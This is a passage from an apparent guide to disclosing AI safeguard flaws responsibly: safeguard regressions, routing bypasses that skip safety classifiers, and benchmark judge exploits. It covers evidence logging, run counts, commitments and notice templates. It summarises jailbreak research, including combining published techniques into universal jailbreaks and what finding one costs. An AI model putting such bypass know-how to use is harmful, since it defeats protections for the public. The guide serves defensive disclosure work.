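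The published accounts do not establish whether Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government. Anthropic's chronology starts with the government becoming aware of the report. Amazon's spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. The complaint that Anthropic had dismissed the finding suggests that Anthropic knew something about it before the shutdown. It could have learned this from officials, who say they spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade it to withdraw the model.

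An evaluator with the same finding on 11 June could have answered some of the six questions in a day. Testing the vulnerabilities on three or four public models would have shown her that the capability gain looked small. Anthropic could repair a hosted model, so a private report had a clear purpose. The technique was probably easy to discover, since ordinary questions were enough. CNAS describes reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable, though Axios says only that at least five other companies called officials. If several teams had found the technique within three days of release, she could not have expected to keep it secret for long. These answers favour telling Anthropic immediately and publishing the result soon after, without the prompts.

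### When the technique is already public

If a technique is already public, an evaluator may see no reason to notify anyone before she publishes. The full-disclosure movement's case for telling users at once is strong here, because attackers already have the technique. Publication also adds little danger, because a public technique already gets the full score for discoverability on Anthropic's scale.

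In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published results of this kind and named the models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each of four models. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

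The results give buyers and governments a reason to press developers with weaker safeguards, and FAR.AI points out that other companies already defend against these techniques. But publication may also help attackers. FAR.AI notes that attackers can switch to another model when one refuses, and they can use a ranking to choose which one to try.

FAR.AI also measured the cost of finding a working universal jailbreak, which was about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. More than $14,200 of searching found none for the other two. This cost is a better guide to how easily others could find a technique than whether the technique is secret. An evaluator gains little by withholding a jailbreak that a stranger can find for $58, but withholding one that took thousands of dollars and a team of experts to find might protect people for months.

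The argument from public knowledge has a limit, because techniques may all be published while nobody knows which combination of them defeats a given model. Sixty techniques can form 34,220 different groups of three. The evaluator can publish the overall success rate and name the general techniques, but she should treat a particular combination that works as a new finding. A developer may also not know that an old technique works on its new model. Emailing the developer takes almost no effort, even if the evaluator decides not to wait for a reply.

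### Separating the result from the method

For many findings, the evaluator can publish how often a safeguard failed and withhold how she got past it. In his study of three models, Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful objectives. He released the evaluation code, the scores and the judges' written reasoning, so readers can check much of the analysis without seeing the attacks.

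But his list of released tools also includes the attacker model, which he had trained to write such prompts without refusing. Someone with the hardware to run it could generate new attacks, so withholding the old ones protects less than it seems to. An evaluator planning a partial release should consider what a capable reader could reconstruct from all the released material together.

Sometimes readers can exploit a flaw just from knowing the result. If a new model version gives dangerous answers to plain requests, anyone who reads "version 5.2 no longer refuses questions about nerve agents" knows how to get them. Naming the host that lacks a classifier has the same effect. In these cases the evaluator can still publish part of the finding, but she has to leave out the topic, the version or the host until someone repairs the flaw.

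### A proposed decision table

The drafts from Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum cover only cyber jailbreaks, and 0DIN's framework covers jailbreaks in certain other fields. None was designed for safeguard regressions, routing bypasses or judge vulnerabilities. The table below is therefore a proposal that applies the six questions to those findings.

| Finding | Publish now | Publish the result, withhold the method | Hold everything |
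|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard regression | The new answers add nothing to what public tools provide | The answers could help a misuser, but the rate can be published without revealing the topic or the prompts | Plain requests get help with severe harm that other tools don't give, and the developer can repair or withdraw the version |
| Provider-routing bypass | The host openly runs the model without the safeguard, and the answers add little to what people can already get | Some hosts lack a safeguard that customers expect, and a warning need not identify them | One route gives access to a dangerous model without its safeguards, any warning would point to that route, and the host or router can close it |
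| Judge vulnerability | The judge rejects correct answers, or the exploit is already public | An exploit can raise scores, so users need to know that the scores are unreliable | Even a warning would reveal how to defeat a live safeguard or take over the computers that run the benchmark |

An evaluator who is unsure how much to hold back should, by default, publish a warning about the flaw but leave out the method for exploiting it. Withholding the whole finding makes sense only while someone is working on a repair. If the recipient of the disclosure declines to act, or if there is evidence in the logs that attackers are already using the flaw, the evaluator should publish the warning, still without the method.

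When nobody can repair a flaw, a researcher may have to withhold the method indefinitely. For example, if a prompt gets expert help with a biological weapon from a model whose weights anyone can download, the prompt will still be unsafe to publish after any disclosure deadline passes. She can still report that the model's safeguards fail, which may lead the developer to hold back similar weights in future.

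A routing bypass can give people more capability even when a model's weights are open. Anyone can in principle run such a model without the developer's classifiers, but a very large one needs expensive hardware and some expertise. A host that offers it without those classifiers for a few cents a question makes it available to many more people.

An evaluator can also publish part of a finding and hold back the rest. In the invented regression at the start, the new model version complied with 45 of 500 requests for help with serious crimes, up from 10. Suppose the evaluator sends those 45 requests to three older public models, and for 42 of them, at least one older model gives an equally useful answer. She can publish the rise in compliance from 2% to 9% and describe the 42 in general terms. The new model's other three answers, all on one subject, go further than anything the older models produce.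 She leaves that subject out of what she publishes, reports it to the developer, and repeats the comparison whenever a new public model appears.

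## How can evidence be preserved while replication is limited?

The developer in the invented regression will want to reproduce the three most dangerous answers before repairing the model, and may reasonably close a report it can't reproduce. But each time the evaluator repeats the requests, she may create another set of dangerous instructions, and anyone she shows them to could leak them. She therefore needs a record complete enough that few people have to repeat the test.

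### What to record during the test

She should save the record as she works, because a hosted model can change overnight and she may have no second chance.

| Item | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Raw requests and responses, including error messages | Another judge can rescore a full answer but not a summary of it |
| Time of each request, with the time zone | The developer can match the request to an update or an outage |
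| Request identifier | The recipient's staff can find the exact entry in their logs |
| Version string | One model name can cover several versions |
| Host, access channel and country | Safeguards can differ between an app and an API, between hosts and between countries |
| System prompt and settings | A recipient who uses different ones may fail to reproduce the finding |
| Judge's version, instructions and verdicts | A later version of the judge may score the same answers differently |
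| Failed attempts | Six successes could come from six tries or from 600 |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access channel and location to fix a flaw. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box, so the evaluator may have to supply them without being asked.

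A missing time zone can discredit an accurate report. Suppose a developer updates a model at 18:00 UTC one day in July, and an evaluator in California sends a request half an hour later, at 11:30 local time. If she records only "11:30", the developer may read it as UTC and conclude that she tested the old version.

Owiredu-Ashley automatically logged every round of his conversations, including the attack prompt, the model's response, and the three judges' scores and reasons. But two of roughly 336 replies from the judges arrived cut off, and his software recovered the scores but lost the written reasons. Evaluators can reduce such losses by saving each raw reply before any program tries to extract a score. They should also remove their account's secret key from the saved requests, since anyone who receives the file could use the key.

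Using hosted models as judges can spread harmful answers to more companies. Owiredu-Ashley's judges came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so when one company's model gave a harmful answer, the other two companies received a copy. To avoid this with the most dangerous answers, an evaluator can run a judge on her own computer or score them by hand.

The recipient's logs may show which model answered, whether a classifier ran and whether other customers have used the same technique. They can also settle an accusation that the researcher forged her transcript, which the transcript alone can't do because she could have typed it herself. But companies often delete logs on a schedule, so her first message should ask the recipient to preserve the entries for her request identifiers without waiting to decide whether the report is valid.

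### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a technique gets past a safeguard in 6 of 10 runs. The observed rate is 60%, but ten runs leave the true rate very uncertain. An exact 95% confidence interval has two limits. The lower one is the true rate at which six or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 26%. The upper one is the rate at which six or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time, about 88%. More runs narrow the interval:

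| Runs that got past the safeguard | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 18 of 30 | 41% to 77% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% to 12% |

Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 30 narrows the interval from 62 points to 37 but produces 12 more harmful answers. Increasing it to 100 would produce another 42.

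Whether the extra answers are worth creating depends on the decision they would inform. If the developer has promised to switch off a feature when any technique works more than a third of the time, 6 successes in 10 runs are not enough evidence, because the true rate could be as low as 26%. With 18 successes in 30 runs, the lower limit is 41%, and the developer has to switch the feature off. But if the threshold is 5%, ten runs are enough, because the lower limit is already five times the threshold and the next 12 sets of instructions would not change the decision.

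A technique that works every time needs even fewer runs, because three successes in three attempts give a higher lower limit on the success rate than six in ten. A single success, however, supports very little. Owiredu-Ashley ran one conversation for each pairing of objective and model, so each of his four jailbreaks is one success in one attempt, and he warns readers not to treat any of his rates as a stable property of a model.

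The evaluator should fix the number of runs before she starts, because the interval will be misleading if she stops whenever the results look striking. She should start a new conversation for each run so that one answer doesn't influence the next. She should also name the interval method in her report. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 31% to 83% for 6 of 10.

She doesn't have to do all the runs herself. If ten runs don't settle the question, the developer's staff can do another twenty on an internal copy of the model, where the answers never leave the company. Most of the repetition belongs in the retest after a repair, because a refusal contains nothing dangerous and it takes many runs to show that failures are rare. Thirty refusals in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 12%, while 300 lower the upper limit to about 1.2%.

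### Harmless stand-in tasks

The recipient can often reproduce a flaw without reproducing the harm. To test a jailbreak, for example, the developer could add an invented chemical to the list of subjects that the classifier blocks in a private copy of the model. If the evaluator's technique gets the model to discuss the invented chemical, the developer has confirmed that the classifier failed without revealing how to make a real one.

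A stand-in can mislead because the model may be more willing to discuss a substance that doesn't exist, or because the developer may have additional safeguards for real weapons that the stand-in doesn't trigger. The evaluator should also run the real request, perhaps three times for thirty runs with the stand-in, to check that the stand-in results apply to it, and report the two rates separately.

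Judge vulnerabilities are easier to demonstrate safely. An exploit that could take over the grading computer need only create an empty file there with an agreed name. If the file appears, the maintainer knows that the submission ran commands outside its permissions.

Antivirus software offers a precedent for detecting routing bypasses. The EICAR test file is harmless, but antivirus programs flag it so that users can check that their protection is on. Similarly, a developer could publish a nonsense phrase that its classifier always blocks, and anyone could send the phrase to a host to see whether the classifier was running. If the host answered, that would be good evidence that the classifier was missing, and the evaluator would not have to send any harmful requests. If the host blocked the phrase, that would not show that the classifier also catches real requests, and a dishonest host could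 block the phrase alone.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

An evaluator who withholds evidence can use a cryptographic commitment to show later that she had it all along. The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file.

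1. She puts the evidence in one file and makes no further changes to it.
2. She generates a long random number, keeps it secret and adds it to the file.
3. She runs the result through a hash function such as SHA-256, which gives 64 characters.
4. She has someone else record the date of the hash, for instance by posting it on a public site or using a timestamping service, because she could set her own computer's clock to any date.
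5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, she publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can hash them and check that the 64 characters match.

The random number keeps people from working out the contents of a short file by guessing. Suppose the file is a single line naming which of 40 hosts lacks a classifier. Without the random number, anyone who guessed the wording could hash all 40 possible lines and see which one matched.

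Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used commitments on a larger scale in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, but over 99% were still unpatched, so outsiders could not check most of the team's claims. The team published 15 hashes of reports and exploits and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of telling the affected party. They describe each value simply as the hash of a document, without mentioning an added random number. Leaving one out matters less for a long exploit, which nobody could guess word for word, than for a one-line finding.

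A matching hash shows that the file existed by the recorded date and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the contents are true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files they haven't yet revealed "could be empty". A hash also doesn't show that a model wrote the transcripts inside, which is one more reason to ask the recipient for its logs. The 15 hashes provide no evidence for the thousands of vulnerabilities they don't cover.

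An evaluator could also cheat by making several commitments. For example, she could commit to one file with the finding that a model has regressed and another with the opposite finding, then reveal only the one that turns out to be right. She can rule this out by announcing how many commitments she has made and promising to open all of them, at least to an independent checker.

An evaluator who may never release her prompts should publish a separate hash of each file, combining each file with a different random number before hashing it. She can then release the scores and settings for readers to check while keeping the prompts secret. If she hashes all the files together, readers can't check any of them until she has released them all.

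### Public and restricted material

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of security weaknesses in language model systems, divides its evidence into a public set and a restricted set. The public set contains the test protocol, scoring rules, summary figures, cleaned-up prompts and notes on what Schwarz removed. The restricted set contains the full transcripts. Schwarz shares these in confidence with the affected companies, so that they can repair their systems and test the repairs, and with the paper's reviewers and editors. Recipients may not pass them on.

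Where a model had written something close to working attack code, Schwarz replaced details such as file paths, system calls and password locations with neutral placeholders but kept the steps in order. Readers can therefore see how the model went wrong, but they can also see the plan of an attack, and a competent programmer might be able to supply many of the missing details. An evaluator can test her redactions by asking a trusted colleague who hasn't seen the original to reconstruct it. If the colleague succeeds in an afternoon, the evaluator has removed too little.

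She should also check for sensitive details that remain outside the text. A file name may reveal the topic, and a public code repository keeps earlier versions of a file after someone edits it. Request identifiers belong in the restricted set, since they are useful only to the company that holds the logs.

Schwarz offers reviewers and affected companies a cryptographic hash of the restricted archive, so they can confirm that everyone received the same data. Schwarz could easily publish the hash too, and it would reveal nothing about the archive's contents if a random number were hashed with them. Other readers could then check that the archive hadn't changed if Schwarz ever released it.

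### Who may see the restricted files

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a more elaborate system. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins such as ricin so that DNA synthesis companies' screening software no longer recognised them. They spent ten months working confidentially with the companies and others on a fix, then published a paper in *Science* without the most dangerous data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the withheld material in tiers based on hazard. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

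Using a third party takes the decision about access away from people with a stake in it. Owiredu-Ashley handles requests for his withheld prompts himself, so he must verify strangers' identities and may have to decide whether to help his own critics. Few evaluators could copy Microsoft, which gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. But a university research office or a coordinator might agree to hold an encrypted archive and apply a written rule about who can open it.

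Most findings need far fewer readers than a paper in *Science*. Besides the recipient, one independent replicator is usually enough. The evaluator gives the replicator the technique and an agreed number of runs. The replicator then publishes only a short statement, for example that the technique worked in 7 of 10 attempts on a certain date. The replicator should have no financial tie to the evaluator or the developer. Carlini and colleagues had professional security contractors check bug reports before sending them out, and the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. This is useful evidence, but an outsider has reason to give it less weight than an independent check because Anthropic hired the contractors.

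The evaluator should encrypt the restricted files and send the key through a different channel, so that someone who breaks into one email account doesn't get both. A log of who opened which file, and when, helps trace a leak. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly recommends that access to biological software depend on the level of risk, and notes that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing use. A log can't stop an approved reader from photographing the screen, so the number of readers matters more than the quality of the log.

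Each recipient should also agree to a deletion date. It has to fall after the repair, the retest and any dispute, and after the evaluator has opened her commitments, because nobody can check a hash against a deleted file. If the technique is too dangerous ever to publish, the replicator can check the file against the public hash and confirm the match before everyone deletes their copies. The rates, settings and redacted transcripts can stay public indefinitely.

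### Material that is illegal to possess

Some output is illegal to keep even as evidence. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, which image and video generators can produce. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a strict-liability case, where a person can break the law without intending harm, and warn that possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. The advice above about saving raw responses does not apply to such material.

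An evaluator who comes across child sexual abuse material should stop the test. She should not repeat the request, take a screenshot, send the file to a colleague or attach it to a report. She should report it to the police or a national body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the United Kingdom. If her software has already saved a copy, she should ask the authorities or a lawyer what to do before she moves or deletes it. Once she has that advice, she may be able to give the developer the time and request identifier, without the output itself, so that its staff can find it.

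Existing reporting systems give little help with this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 and credit only the AI Incident Database with guidance on such material, although Google's programme directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content. Reporting through FLARE-AI, the system they propose, begins with a question about such material. If the reporter answers yes, the system directs them to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report through its usual route.

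Not generating this material is safer than any procedure for handling it afterwards. Automated tests usually save every output, so someone testing an image generator should leave this category out unless she works with an organisation legally allowed to handle it. Other material, such as terrorist manuals, is also illegal to possess in some countries, so evaluators should take legal advice before collecting it.

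### Can a withheld method count as science?

Science depends on other people being able to check results. If they can't see the method or evidence, they have to take the evaluator's word for it, and an honest mistake may survive for years. When Microsoft consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about its protein study, some urged full transparency for this reason.

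*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) faced the same objection. The team, most of them at Google, had designed more efficient quantum circuits for breaking the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. They wanted to warn people that a smaller quantum computer than expected could break it, because owners of vulnerable systems might wait if they overestimated the size needed. But they did not want to publish the circuits, and they concede that estimates without supporting data "can appear unscientific".

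They used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. They wrote a public program that checks whether a circuit of a stated size correctly performs the most computationally demanding step of the attack on 9,000 random inputs, then published a proof that their secret circuit had passed. The program derives the inputs from the circuit itself, which makes it very hard to choose inputs on which a faulty circuit happens to work. The proof reveals two features of the design, but both were common in earlier work.

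This is much stronger than a commitment, because the reader learns that the secret circuit works, not just that a file exists. An evaluator could in principle prove in the same way that a secret submission receives full marks from a simple judge program. She couldn't do this for a hosted model, because she doesn't have the weights and can't run the model inside the proof.

For most safeguard findings, the more modest reply to the objection is therefore that an independent replicator can confirm the rate and qualified researchers can apply to see the rest. Microsoft argues that its access tiers let others repeat and extend the work, and *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

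Restricted access can leave errors unnoticed, because a committee will tend to approve established researchers and may turn away an unknown student who might have found the mistake. How much this matters depends on the claim. If an evaluator reports that a technique worked in 18 of 30 runs on a certain date, one competent replicator can check most of that claim. A single replication is poor support for the claim that the technique would work on every model of a certain design, so the evaluator should either release enough for other researchers to test it or limit her claim to the models she tried.

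## What should the initial notice contain?

The initial notice, the first private message about a finding, usually goes to someone who triages reports, deciding whether each one is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. That person may have a long queue. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities that its models helped find in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629. The CVE Program (2026), which runs the official catalogue of software vulnerabilities, surveyed participants at an online forum in July, and their answers suggested that triage was the main bottleneck. An evaluator's notice is more likely to get through triage if a single page contains all the facts the reader needs to sort it.

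### Twelve fields and their uses

No standard form covers safeguard regressions, routing bypasses and judge vulnerabilities together, so the list below is a proposal. It builds on CERT/CC's *Basic Vulnerability Report Form* and the Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures*. Both deal with software bugs, so the list adds details that AI findings need.

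| Field | What to write | What the recipient does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The finding in two or three sentences, without the method | Decides which team should read the rest |
| Affected version | The dated version string, and the last version without the flaw | Loads the same version and looks for the change that caused the flaw |
| Deployment condition | Interface, host, route, region, mode and system prompt | Recreates the test |
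| Safeguard or score affected | What failed, and what should have happened | Finds the staff responsible for that component |
| Impact | What a misuser gains that he didn't have before | Sets the priority |
| Observed rate | Failures and total runs | Works out how many runs a reproduction and a retest will need |
| Who else may be affected | Other models, hosts, apps or benchmarks, with tested cases kept apart from guesses | Warns suppliers and customers, or brings in a coordinator |
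| Who already knows | Everyone the evaluator has told, and any sign of misuse | Judges how long the finding is likely to stay secret |
| Publication plans | What she will publish, where and when | Plans its own announcement and the work before it |
| Proposed timeline | Dates for a first reply and an estimate of the repair time | Accepts the dates or suggests others |
| Requested action | The first thing the recipient should do | Gives the task to someone |
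| Secure contact | A name, a time zone and an encrypted route | Asks for the method |

The deployment condition needs the most detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a problem occurred in the API, in a playground (a web page for trying out models) or on another company's platform. Some also wanted to know the reporter's country, because it can affect a developer's duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act. An evaluator who lives in Canada but sends her requests through a server in Germany should mention both countries.

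Researchers consulted by the same team suggested describing the desired behaviour alongside the observed behaviour. For a regression, the evaluator can cite the old version's refusals as the desired behaviour, and for a missing classifier, they can quote the promise of one in the documentation. The researchers also doubted that outsiders could tell what had caused a problem in a closed system, which is another reason to label any explanation as a guess.

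To describe impact, the notice should explain what an attacker gains that he didn't have before, a useful question from CERT/CC's form. For example, it could state that three of the model's answers go further than anything three older public models gave. This helps the recipient more than a severity score without reasons, and stating only that the model answered 45 harmful requests wouldn't show what the attacker gained. Some harms, such as subtle misinformation, look minor in a single conversation but serious across millions, so the notice should also specify the scale.

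The observed rate should exclude any answer that led the evaluator to repeat a request. If she repeats the three most dangerous requests in the hypothetical regression twice each, only the six repeats count toward the rate.

The evaluator decides her own publication plans, but the timeline she gives the vendor is a request. CERT/CC warns vendors not to assume they are in a binding negotiation with the reporter, since the reporter may tell anyone and the vendor has no obligation to keep the reporter informed. OpenSSF advises giving a disclosure timeline at the start, while CERT/CC's *Reporter Vulnerability Response Process* recommends asking the vendor how long a fix will take. The evaluator can do both by giving her publication date and asking whether the fix will be ready by then.

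Each finding should have its own notice. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks for one vulnerability per report, along with any recommended fixes. If an evaluator reports a model regression and a host's missing classifier together, one team may fix its own problem and close the report while the other problem remains.

### What existing forms collect

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security organisations, incident databases and others, using versions of the forms from July 2025 to January 2026. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some of the forms appear below, with the team's own FLARE-AI for comparison. MITRE is a US research nonprofit, and its ATLAS project collects reports of attacks on AI.

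| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google's AI bug bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

A form with more fields doesn't necessarily collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's seven fields cover 11 kinds, while the AI Incident Database's 19 fields cover nine. FLARE-AI covers the most, partly because the team that built it also chose the categories.

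Most of the forms have few separate fields beyond one for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this because it affects how quickly they must act.

An evaluator should read the recipient's current policy as well as its form, because the form may omit information that the policy covers. Under its policy, Anthropic asks reporters to include any plans for public disclosure, but the survey found no field for them on its form. That form is also out of date, since Anthropic has closed the programme it belonged to and now sends reporters to its bug bounty. If a form has too few fields, the evaluator can paste the whole notice into the description box, with each field on its own line.

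### FLARE-AI's form and OpenAI's list

FLARE-AI begins with a screen for child sexual abuse material and questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously. These two answers determine which of four kinds of report the person fills in: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the categories of impact and the time. The team made contact details optional after hearing that requiring them would deter anonymous reporters, so the identifier apparently doesn't have to be a name. The optional fields also include steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical results, location, publication status and the session identifiers that let a developer find the right log entries. A valid report with only the required fields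 may therefore describe a flaw that nobody can reproduce.

The finished report is available as JSON, a text format that labels every fact, or as JSON-LD, which also links the labels to shared definitions. Software at different organisations can then match reports about the same model, even if one organisation's form uses "system" where another's uses "product". FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

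Filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their tool is meant to let a reporter write once and notify everyone affected. When it launched on 1 July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. The team has tried it with security researchers but has not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

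The sample report in the FLARE-AI paper shows how much a report's precision still depends on what people enter. It describes an attack that extracts part of a model's weights. It lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines the access channels that developers wanted to tell apart. It gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo", with no date, and the prevalence as "uncommon", with no number of attempts. According to the free text, the attack needs the API, but a program that sorted reports by the system field would also list ChatGPT as affected.

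OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has a shorter list for the reports the company sends about flaws in other organisations' software. A report typically includes a summary of the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, steps or code that reproduce the flaw. It may also come with a reproduction aid such as a Docker image, which is a packaged copy of the software environment in which the flaw appears.

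The list doesn't include how often the problem occurs, probably because most software bugs behave the same way each time. It also leaves out who else is affected, who already knows and when OpenAI will publish. The last omission is consistent with the rest of the policy, which doesn't commit OpenAI to strict publication dates. An evaluator of AI systems needs those fields, but she can still use the list's reproduction aid. For a judge vulnerability, this could be a packaged copy of the benchmark, and for a hosted model it could be a short script that contains every setting but none of the prompts.

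### Proving the finding without sending the method

Published advice conflicts on how much the initial notice should include. OpenSSF tells finders to send an example exploit only after they have a secure channel to the maintainers. But CERT/CC says its staff give low priority to reports without an exploit or a proposed patch, and may decline them, so an evaluator who withholds too much may never get a reply.

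For hosted models, the notice can give request identifiers instead of the prompts and answers. The developer's staff can look these up in their own logs, while anyone else who sees the message learns only that the model answers something it shouldn't. This works only if the recipient runs the service and has kept the logs. Otherwise, the evaluator can send a redacted transcript or the result of a harmless stand-in task, or offer to demonstrate the flaw on a video call.

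She has good reasons to keep the full method out of the first message. Ordinary email isn't secure, and a message to a general address may go to a shared inbox and then into a ticket system that hundreds of employees can search. The first reader may not work for the developer, since Bugcrowd handles triage for OpenAI's bug bounty. The same caution applies to FLARE-AI, because a reporter can send one report to many organisations. Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that would give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public ones. Until the routing is fully working, a reporter should keep the method out of every field.

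The evaluator can release the details in stages:

1. The initial notice contains the claim, the rate and enough evidence for the recipient to check that the finding is real.
2. The recipient names a person to handle it. The evaluator confirms that person's identity through contact details published on the company's own site, since an impostor could supply false ones in a reply. She also asks who else will read the files.
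3. She sends the smallest set of prompts and settings that reproduces the flaw, in encrypted form.
4. Once the recipient has reproduced it, she sends the variations that its staff need to design and test a repair.

PGP, a widely used system for encrypting email, is the usual choice for the third step. If one side can't use it, CERT/CC suggests an encrypted zip file or a company upload service. The evaluator should send the method once the channel and the person are confirmed, even if the two sides still disagree about the publication date. Withholding it to gain leverage would delay the repair.

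When the details are harmless, as when a benchmark's judge rejects correct answers, the evaluator can send the maintainer everything at once. Whether she sends the details at once or in stages, OpenSSF recommends writing the first report so that it can also serve as the public one. A notice that leaves out the method is already close to what she could publish.

### A specimen notice

The following notice continues the invented example of a regression in Heron, an imaginary model. The evaluator sends it to the developer's security address on 6 October 2026.

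> Subject: Safeguard regression in Heron 4.2  
> Summary: Heron 4.2 answers more requests for help with serious crimes than Heron 4.1. Three answers, all on one subject, go further than those of three older public models. I have left out the subject and the prompts.  
> Version: I compared heron-4.2-2026-09-21 with heron-4.1-2026-06-15.  
> Conditions: I called your API directly from Canada on 5 October 2026, 14:00 to 17:00 UTC, with default settings and no system prompt.  
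> Safeguard: The regression is in the refusal of plain requests. I don't know whether the model or a classifier changed.  
> Impact: The three answers may help someone cause severe harm. I have not checked whether the instructions would work.  
> Rate: Heron 4.2 answered 45 of 500 requests and Heron 4.1 answered 10, including 5 that both answered. Heron 4.2 also answered all six repeats of the three worst requests.  
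> Others affected: Apps built on Heron 4.2 are probably affected. I tested no other hosts.  
> Who knows: One colleague knows. I have seen no sign of misuse.  
> Publication: On 20 November I plan to publish the two rates, without the subject or prompts.  
> Timeline: Please acknowledge this by 9 October and tell me by 16 October how long a repair will take.  
> Request: Please preserve your logs for requests 7f31, 80c4 and 9a2e, which produced the three answers, and name someone who can receive the prompts securely.  
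> Contact: I am Ines Duarte, an independent evaluator in Toronto (UTC−4). I attach my PGP key.

The dates are only examples. The developer's staff can confirm the worst part of the finding in a few minutes by opening three log entries. They can also run the paired test themselves, because the notice gives the number of requests on which only one version failed.

Duarte admits that she doesn't know which layer changed and hasn't tested the instructions. If she had claimed that the model "teaches anyone to commit mass murder", an expert who found a mistake in one of the answers might have dismissed the whole report. Anyone who stole the notice would still learn that Heron 4.2 has a weakness, so it should go only to the security address.

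### Changes for a host, a router or a benchmark owner

The lines about the timeline and secure contact can stay the same for other recipients, but most of the other lines change. The examples below are also invented.

| Field | Notice to a host or router | Notice to a benchmark owner |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Host B answers requests for Heron 4.1 that the developer's own API blocks. | A submission can get full marks without doing the tasks. |
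| Version | Heron 4.1 as listed on 5 October, with the version string and precision that Host B reports. | Benchmark release 2.3, with the version of the scoring program. |
| Conditions | Requests pinned to Host B with fallbacks off. I sent the same prompts to the developer's API during the same hours. | Official set-up on my own computer. I changed no code and submitted nothing to the leaderboard. |
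| Safeguard or score | The classifier described in the developer's documentation. I don't know whether your agreement requires it. | The total score. |
| Impact | Apps that use your default routing may lack a filter their makers expect. | Published scores may be too high. I have no evidence that any listed model used this flaw. |
| Rate | Host B answered 30 of 300 requests and the developer's API answered 3. Host B answered 28 the next day. | 392 of 400 tasks gave full marks, in both of two runs. |
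| Others affected | I tested two other hosts and found no gap. | Other benchmarks that use the same test software; I have not checked them. |
| Who knows | The developer, Host B and the router each received a notice today. | One researcher, who confirmed the result. |
| Publication | The number of hosts without the classifier, with no names until the gap is closed. | A warning that scores are unreliable, without the exploit. |
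| Request | Host B: please check whether the classifier is running. Router: please stop sending this model's traffic to Host B meanwhile. | Please pause new leaderboard entries and tell me who can receive the exploit. |

The notice about a routing bypass goes to several companies that may blame one another, so each version should list the other recipients and carry the same reference number. The router's logs can show which host received a request but may not show whether a classifier ran, so the notice should also include the host's own request identifiers if the host supplies them.

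For a language model judge, the rate line in the benchmark notice would instead give the share of verdicts that changed, such as 37 of 50 pairs of answers. Benchmark owners may have less time than a company's security team. OpenSSF notes that most open-source projects have one or two developers, often volunteers, and that repairs may therefore take longer. Attaching a tested patch to the second message could save such a maintainer several days.

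### Common faults

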